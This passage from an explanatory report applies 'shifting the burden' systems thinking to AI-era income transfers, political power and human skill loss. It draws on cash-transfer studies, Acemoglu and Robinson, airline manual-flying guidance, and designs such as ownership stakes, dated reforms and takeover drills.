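| Broockman and colleagues | $1,000 a month for three years, from non-profits | None found |
| Hirvonen and colleagues | €560 a month for two years, from the Finnish state without conditions | Up about 3 points |
| Akee and colleagues | About $4,700 a year from casino profits | Up 8 to 20 points among children from poorer families, none among parents |
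| Mahdavi | $100 a month from Alaska's oil revenue | Down 10 to 20 points among people paid just before an election |

#### A transfer that created its own defenders

Social Security, the American public pension, is a much larger and older transfer than any of these. Andrea Campbell, in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), argues that it helped turn older Americans into one of the country's most politically active groups. The pension gave them money, free time and a benefit to defend, which organisations for older people could use to recruit them. When politicians proposed cuts, older people protested in large numbers. Those with low incomes, who depended most on the pension, were especially active in defending it.

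In this case the transfer made people better able to act together, but they mostly used that ability to protect the transfer rather than to demand a change in who owns companies. Social Security recipients had also paid into the system while they worked and felt they had earned their pensions. People who receive AI dividends without ever having had a job might find it harder to argue that they earned them.

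Overall, the evidence does little to support the idea that money makes people politically passive. The studies are much less informative about structural reform, because nobody has measured whether a lasting, nationwide income reduces support for changing who owns companies.

### What if nobody needs people's work?

All these studies took place in economies that needed workers. Even the unemployed people in Finland lived in a country that relied on taxes from people with jobs. Higher turnout therefore doesn't show that a government would respond to voters whose labour it didn't need.

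In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote, when the new voters could use it to tax the rich. They argue that the elites could have offered payments instead, but poor people could threaten revolution only at certain times, such as during an economic crisis, and everybody knew the payments might stop once the danger had passed. The vote was harder to take back, so it made the promise of future redistribution believable.

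In a simplified version with invented numbers, the outcome depends on leverage. Suppose a successful uprising would be worth 3 units a year to the poor. The elite can pay them up to 10 units in any year when an uprising is possible, and pays nothing in other years.

| How often an uprising is possible | Average payment per year | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Every second year | 5 | Payments are enough to prevent an uprising |
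| One year in ten | 1 | Payments aren't enough, so the elite has to share power |
| Never | 0 | The elite has no need to pay or to share power |

The first row supports the critics of transfers, because payments replace reform. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may help explain why Germany's government, facing a strong socialist movement, built a welfare state but did not extend political power to a comparable degree. The last row matches the fear of Kulveit and colleagues that AI could replace police and soldiers as well as workers, and could help a government stop protests before they begin.

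People who expect to move from the first row to the last have reason to ask early for changes that are hard to reverse, rather than rely on payments that continue only while the recipients are a threat. But an elite that expects the same shift has a reason to stall, and generous temporary payments would be a good way to do so. This is the strongest form of the critics' case. It requires only that people accept the payments in place of something more durable, not that the payments change anyone's political views.

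The model fits today's democracies imperfectly, because most adults already have the vote. Governments also support many people whose labour they don't need. Older Americans, for example, do little paid work but have great political influence. That influence may depend partly on younger relatives who work and pay taxes, but it is some evidence that votes and organisation can matter without economic leverage.

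Resource wealth doesn't always produce unresponsive governments. Mahdavi notes that Alaska gets between 65 and 90 per cent of its state revenue from oil and gas, yet remains a democracy with a free press and strong legal rights. Norway is another exception. Both had democratic institutions before they became rich from oil, which suggests that these institutions can survive a new source of income. But their oil industries and governments still needed people to run them, so we can't tell from either place what would happen if AI did most of the work.

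### Is the problem poverty or lack of power?

Whether transfers are a symptomatic fix depends on what problem they are meant to solve. If the problem is poverty, a large and reliable income is a fundamental solution, because being poor means not having enough money. It may even be better than creating jobs to do work that nobody needs. A decline in demand for other reforms would then not be worrying, because the problem would already be solved.

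If the problem is people's lack of power, income transfers treat only a symptom. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live comfortably on redistribution or a basic income, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions and people have less and less control over what the economy produces. They consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls, though some readers may find it acceptable.

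The two problems are connected because an income that others can take away is not a reliable cure for poverty. Even someone who cares only about poverty therefore needs enough political power to protect the payments. That might only require making the payments very hard for future governments to cut, rather than controlling every AI company.

Changing who owns AI may not be a fundamental solution either. Public shares without votes would provide income but no control. The Sanders plan includes votes, but they would be cast by a commission whose members are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. If the government stopped responding to citizens, the commission probably would too, and the burden would again have shifted to the state. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid growth. England's landowning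 aristocrats began the industrial revolution rich and powerful, but lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Is it wrong to withhold relief to keep up the pressure?

Someone who accepts the whole chain might conclude that reformers should oppose transfers until they have won structural changes. This would keep people in hardship so that they stay angry. The moral objection is that it uses their suffering for a political goal they may not share, and the people who decide to withhold the money would rarely go without it themselves.

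A strike also involves hardship for the sake of reform, but the workers who lose their wages usually vote for it and can call it off. Unions often pay them from a strike fund, which relieves their hardship and puts more pressure on the employer, because the workers can hold out longer. Relief can therefore add to people's bargaining power as long as the other side can't cut it off.

Withholding transfers would certainly cause hardship, while the evidence that it would increase demand for reform is weak. A defender of withholding might accept a few years of hardship for even a slightly better chance of preventing people from permanently losing their influence. But in the American experiment, an extra $12,000 a year changed neither participation nor policy preferences very much, so withholding such a sum seems unlikely to increase pressure. If the North Carolina results apply more widely, withholding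 transfers might also leave poor children less likely to vote as adults.

The practical reply is that governments can enact relief and reform together. The Sanders bill, for example, includes both a dividend and voting shares. People who want the money would then have a reason to support the reform as well. *50% tax on AI companies?* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted public ownership both to improve people's lives and to "block oligarch decisions".

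Combining relief with structural reform can make a bill harder to pass, because companies that would accept a dividend may fight hard against losing control. According to The New Republic, the bill is unlikely to pass. If its supporters refused to accept relief on its own, people without work would have to wait for a vote that might never succeed, and the moral objection would apply again. Passing relief first avoids this, but reformers would then need another way to keep the government committed to structural reform.

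## How can the pattern be stopped or reversed?

Reformers who accept relief first use it to gain time. Braun similarly advises managers to use a symptomatic fix only for this purpose, and to work on the fundamental solution while the fix is in place. Both have to start together because the fundamental solution is slow. In the insurance example, training one new adjuster a year was enough only if it began immediately.

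This is hard when the quick fix and the lasting one need the same people. The staff who could redesign a chip factory's schedule may be busy rushing late orders. Buying time could then mean hiring temporary help or letting some customers wait.

In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows also advises intervenors to build up the system's own ability to solve the problem and then withdraw. People who depend on an intervenor should rebuild their ability before they give up the help, and should start immediately, because withdrawal gets harder the longer they wait. She also suggests that would-be helpers ask what is keeping the system from correcting the problem itself. At the insurance branch, the answer might be that local adjusters never get to work on complex claims. Head office could then send an expert to settle each complex claim with a local adjuster, which would be slower at first but would train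 the adjuster.

Managers need to watch capacity as well as the symptom. At the insurance branch, every claim was settled, so only a count of skilled adjusters would have revealed the problem.

All this advice depends on identifying the loops correctly. O'Mara and colleagues used 11 archetypes to reanalyse a project on childhood obesity in Amsterdam, and found places to intervene that the original analysis had missed. The study did not test whether intervening there reduces obesity, so these remain hypotheses about where to act.

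### Solution links and organisational boundaries

Braun tells managers to look for links they could add or break. Eric Wolstenholme, a system dynamics consultant, is more specific about which link to add. In *Towards the definition and use of a core set of archetypal structures* (2003), he reduced the familiar archetypes to four generic ones. Each has an intended loop and an unintended one, and either can be balancing or reinforcing. The table is based on the summary in his 2004 lecture, *Using generic system archetypes to support thinking and modelling*.

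| Generic archetype | Intended loop | Unintended loop | Familiar archetypes it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underachievement | Reinforcing | Balancing | Limits to growth, tragedy of the commons, growth and underinvestment |
| Out of control | Balancing | Reinforcing | Fixes that fail, shifting the burden, accidental adversaries |
| Relative achievement | Reinforcing | Reinforcing | Success to the successful |
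| Relative control | Balancing | Balancing | Escalation, eroding goals |

Wolstenholme pairs each of these problem archetypes with a solution archetype. In the problem archetype, people in one part of an organisation get the result they want, but their action sets off a reaction in another part. The solution archetype adds a link that reduces the reaction while the original action continues. People therefore don't always have to give up a fix to stop it from failing.

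Wolstenholme also draws the boundary between the two parts of the organisation, which ordinary archetype diagrams leave out. People who apply a fix often can't see the side effect because it happens in another department, which usually also controls the best remedy. He wants people to be able to see across these boundaries, which he says should be more like "net curtains" than "heavy drapes".

His main example comes from British healthcare. When a hospital is short of beds, its managers can decide on their own to discharge patients early. Some of those patients get worse at home and return, taking up beds again. The solution link is to prevent readmissions by choosing carefully whom to discharge and supporting them at home.

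Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital frees 100 bed-days by sending 50 patients home two days early. If one in five returns for ten days, readmissions use up all 100. If support at home halves the readmissions, the hospital gains 50 bed-days and early discharge becomes worthwhile.

But the support has to come from services outside the hospital, which are also overstretched. Wolstenholme thinks joint planning between hospitals and these services takes about 15 years to develop and carry out in Britain. That helps explain why managers prefer a fix they can apply alone.

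His scheme puts both of this report's archetypes in the same class, but they need different remedies. In "fixes that fail", the added link has to reduce how much the fix worsens the problem, as support for discharged patients does. In "shifting the burden", it has to protect people's will or ability to use the lasting remedy.

### What airlines have learned about manual flying

Airlines have faced a version of the AI skill problem for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that pilots use automation for 90 per cent of flight time (U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, 2016). In January 2013, the FAA issued an alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, that encouraged but did not require airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. The European regulator, EASA (2013), issued a similar non-mandatory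 reminder.

The FAA gave more detail in a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit, and to let them do so for the entire departure and arrival at least periodically. It said the captain should decide case by case, based on factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA also warned against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they were based on scientific evidence. This guidance is milder than the advice to minimise autopilot use that Bastani and colleagues attribute to the FAA.

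The FAA did not measure whether its first alert worked. Three years later, the Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not know whether airlines had increased manual flying and had no way to find out how often pilots flew by hand. Two of the nine airlines investigators visited actively discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, according to PBS's *Report government not ensuring airline pilots skills are sharp*.

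After the second alert, the FAA planned a *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2021). Its questionnaire for training staff, the *SAFO Survey for Training*, asks what each airline changed and what data it used to judge the results. The answers could show what airlines did, but measuring the effect on pilots' skill would require comparing how well they flew before and after the changes.

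Manual flying still seems to be rare. Pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average, according to *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, a regional aviation safety group for the Americas. The advisory gives no earlier figure for those airlines, so we can't tell whether the alerts made any difference.

There is better evidence that practice itself matters. RASG-PA cites a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, who had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots of smaller aircraft, who take off and land more often, made smaller errors than pilots of long-haul aircraft. Beyond the first 2,000 or 3,000 hours, total flying time seemed to matter less than daily practice. But the pilots were not randomly assigned to their aircraft, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

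The same advisory cites a 2011 thesis by Puentes, which reports that after a break, flying skill returned to as much as 75 per cent of proficiency within five minutes of practice, though a pilot may not have that long when an autopilot has just failed.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade press article about a survey of about 22 airlines, suggests why pilots practise so little. Many airlines discourage or prohibit manual flying on passenger flights. Pilots also fear looking bad if the airline's data monitoring flags small deviations. Less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, although they probably need it more. RASG-PA recommends that airlines accept larger deviations from pilots who are practising and reassure them they won't be punished.

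### Protecting skill from AI

The airlines' experience suggests that an organisation may achieve little by encouraging unaided work if it also penalises people for the results. A company that ranks programmers by output, for example, gives them good reason to avoid practising without AI. The table compares four measures that schools or employers could take.

| Measure | Link it acts on | Main cost | Who has reason to neglect it | Evidence that it works |
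|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved practice without AI | More use of AI leads to less practice | Lost output | Managers with output targets and workers ranked by speed | Indirect: pilots who fly by hand more often do it better |
| Assistance that withholds answers | The same link, because users still do the work themselves | Slower work | Users with deadlines and companies that sell fast assistants | The tutor version in the Turkish school experiment avoided the plain chatbot's harm |
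| Periodic takeover drills | Low capacity leads to a slow takeover | Interrupted work | Managers who have never seen the AI fail | Indirect: flying skill returns quickly with practice |
| Tests of unaided performance | A fall in capacity leads to pressure to restore it | Time and anxiety | Managers who would have to pay for retraining | Tests can detect a decline but don't repair it |

Reserving some tasks for practice by hand adds more time as AI improves. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. If the AI cuts this to half an hour, doing ten of the tasks by hand raises the total from 50 hours to 55. If the AI cuts it to six minutes, doing ten by hand raises the total from 10 hours to 19.

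Nobody knows how much practice is enough. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone who always does a fifth of her tasks herself ends up with a skill of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and she would have to do two-thirds of them to stay at 0.5. Those figures depend on the model's uncalibrated assumption about how fast people forget. An employer could get a better answer by randomly assigning programmers to different amounts of unaided work and testing them all after six months.

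A tool that gives hints takes less extra time, because people can practise while doing ordinary work. But anyone in a hurry can switch to a chatbot that gives the full answer. Schools can get around this by setting exams without AI, which give students a reason to use the hints, but employers seldom test their staff this way.

In a takeover drill, a team works without AI for a day or a week. Its managers find out how far output drops, whether anyone understands the AI-written parts of the system, and whether the necessary records exist. Drills are better for refreshing skills than for teaching them, so new staff who have never worked without AI would need training first.

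Tests and drills should include reviewing work as well as producing it. The Office of Inspector General cites a 1994 safety study that found monitoring errors by pilots in 31 of 37 airline accidents. Yet when the Office examined 19 simulator training plans, only 5 specifically mentioned monitoring. Reviewers of AI-written code have a similar job to monitoring pilots. An employer could plant known errors in code and record how many the reviewers find without AI.

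Test results help only if somebody acts on them. In an airline survey reported by Halldale, 30 per cent of respondents admitted they knew little about their pilots' manual flying proficiency. One speaker described safety departments that tell training departments to fix hard landings without knowing the cause. An employer could make action on test results more likely by deciding in advance what score will trigger more practice and whose budget will pay for it.

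### Protecting reform when people receive transfers

Workers can't regain lost bargaining power through practice, so they would have to use it while they still have it. Three designs might help them get something that lasts.

#### Ownership stakes

Shares in AI companies would give people leverage that doesn't depend on their work, which addresses the last step in the chain the critics describe. For this purpose, the votes attached to the shares matter more than the dividends. Under the Sanders bill, a commission would cast those votes. Citizens could cast them directly instead, but millions of small shareholders would find it hard to act together, and people short of money might sell their shares unless the law prevented it.

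The companies' existing shareholders would bear most of the cost and have the strongest reason to resist. A government might also prefer to keep the votes for itself. The cash experiments don't show whether citizen shareholders would gain real influence over companies, because the payments carried no votes.

#### Constitutional or trust protection

A country could write the payments into its constitution, or put the assets that fund them in a trust that the government can't spend. Either step would also act on the last link, by making it harder for a government to cut payments to people who have lost their leverage. Like the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, the payments would be hard to take back.

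A fixed payment is less flexible, so it could become too small after prices rise or too expensive in a crisis. A government in office has reason to neglect this design because it would lose control over a large budget.

The history of Social Security is encouraging, but voters protected that programme, so its history provides little evidence about legal protection. A constitution also works only if the government obeys it. Secure payments could even reduce the pressure for other reforms more than insecure payments would, because people would no longer have to campaign to keep their payments.

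#### Relief tied to dated reforms

A single law could start payments immediately and commit the government to a structural reform by a fixed date. Reformers then wouldn't have to begin a new campaign after the payments had eased people's hardship and reduced the demand for reform.

If the payments stop when the government misses the date, the people who need them suffer for a delay they didn't cause. It would be fairer to penalize those who can block the reform. For example, AI companies' contributions could rise every year until the reform takes effect. Alternatively, voting shares could pass to the public automatically on the date unless lawmakers voted to prevent it.

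The deadline also has to come early enough. In the earlier illustration, workers had about six years to act, so a deadline in the third year would leave them time to respond if the government broke its promise, but one in the eighth year would not.

A firm deadline could make the law harder to pass and force the government to rush a complicated reform. Politicians also have reason to choose a date after they expect to leave office, or to change it as it approaches. For example, one sponsor of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit law was soon willing to change the law's limits.

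### Gradual or abrupt withdrawal?

Meadows says people can sometimes give up a dependence gradually, or first adopt a policy that repairs the damage, such as insulating homes before oil gets more expensive. In other cases, they have to stop all at once and endure the consequences.

The backlog model shows what each approach might achieve after reliance on an outside helper has reduced the staff's capacity from 0.5 to 0.2. The table uses the model's equations to compare ending the help all at once with two alternatives. In one, the organisation reduces the help steadily over a year. In the other, it trains its staff until they regain half of their lost capacity, then ends the help while the backlog is still 20.

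| How the help ends | Peak backlog | Extra waiting (case-weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 35 | 340 |
| Steadily over a year | 27 | 365 |
| All at once, after training restores half of the lost capacity | 26 | 140 |

Gradual withdrawal lowers the peak but doesn't reduce the total waiting. In this model, staff who get no separate training relearn only while the backlog is above its normal level, so a slower withdrawal spreads the same relearning over a longer time. Training staff first cuts the extra waiting by more than half, which supports Meadows's advice to restore ability before removing help. The figures leave out the cost of the training, which a manager would have to weigh against the waiting it prevents.

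Lowering the backlog's peak is still valuable if a large backlog does lasting damage. In Repenning and Henderson's model, for instance, managers under enough pressure cut the investment they need to recover. Gradual withdrawal is politically vulnerable, though, because each step gives people another chance to postpone the next.

Wolstenholme recommends nearly the opposite order to Meadows. He argues that organisations must first remove the emergency measures they have come to rely on, or they won't get the full benefit of a lasting solution. His order suits a fix that uses up resources the lasting solution needs, as expediting uses up a factory's time, because removing the fix frees those resources. Meadows's order is better when the fix does work that nobody else can do yet, as at the insurance branch, because removing it first would leave that work undone.

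When a quick fix has only removed the pressure to learn, stopping it abruptly may be the simplest choice. The architects who relied on their intern to scan blueprints could have learned to do it themselves in a morning if he had refused. But a hospital whose young doctors have always worked with AI would need to train them to work without it before switching it off.

### When is permanent dependence reasonable?

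Sometimes people have no good reason to withdraw a fix. Permanent dependence is reasonable if the fix is reliable, the lost capacity has little value, and something else can take over if the fix fails. Pocket calculators meet all three conditions for most adults. They rarely break, few people need to do long division by hand, and anyone whose calculator fails can borrow another.

A rough calculation can help in less obvious cases. Suppose a company's 100 programmers would have to spend 5 per cent of their time practising without AI to keep their skills, which is five programmer-years of work every year. If the chance of losing AI for a long period is 2 per cent a year, the practice is worthwhile only if it would prevent a loss of at least 250 programmer-years each time AI is lost. That is two and a half years of work by all 100 programmers, so the company might reasonably let the skills decline.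 If the chance were 20 per cent, the practice would only have to prevent a loss of 25 programmer-years.

This calculation assumes the skill is useful only when the AI stops working. If programmers also need it to notice mistakes in the AI's code, it is useful every day and may be worth keeping even if the AI never breaks down. A company whose code controls medical equipment or trains new AI models should therefore be slower to accept dependence on AI than one that makes simple websites.

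A choice that is reasonable for one organisation may also be risky for all of them together. One company can let its skills lapse because it could hire experienced programmers from elsewhere in an emergency. If every company does the same, there will eventually be nobody to hire. No company has much reason to prevent this on its own, so governments, universities or professional bodies may need to preserve a reserve of skilled people.

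Income transfers usually don't meet the third condition. A person who lives on payments from the state can't switch to another state if the payments stop, as someone who loses an AI service can often switch to another service. Depending on transfers is more reasonable where recipients have enough political power to protect their payments, as older Americans do.

Depending on a fix can start out sensible and become a mistake. A supplier may raise its prices once its customers can no longer leave, or a skill that seemed useless may turn out to be needed to check the work. People who choose to depend on a fix should decide who will review that choice, and do so before the last people who could manage without the fix retire.
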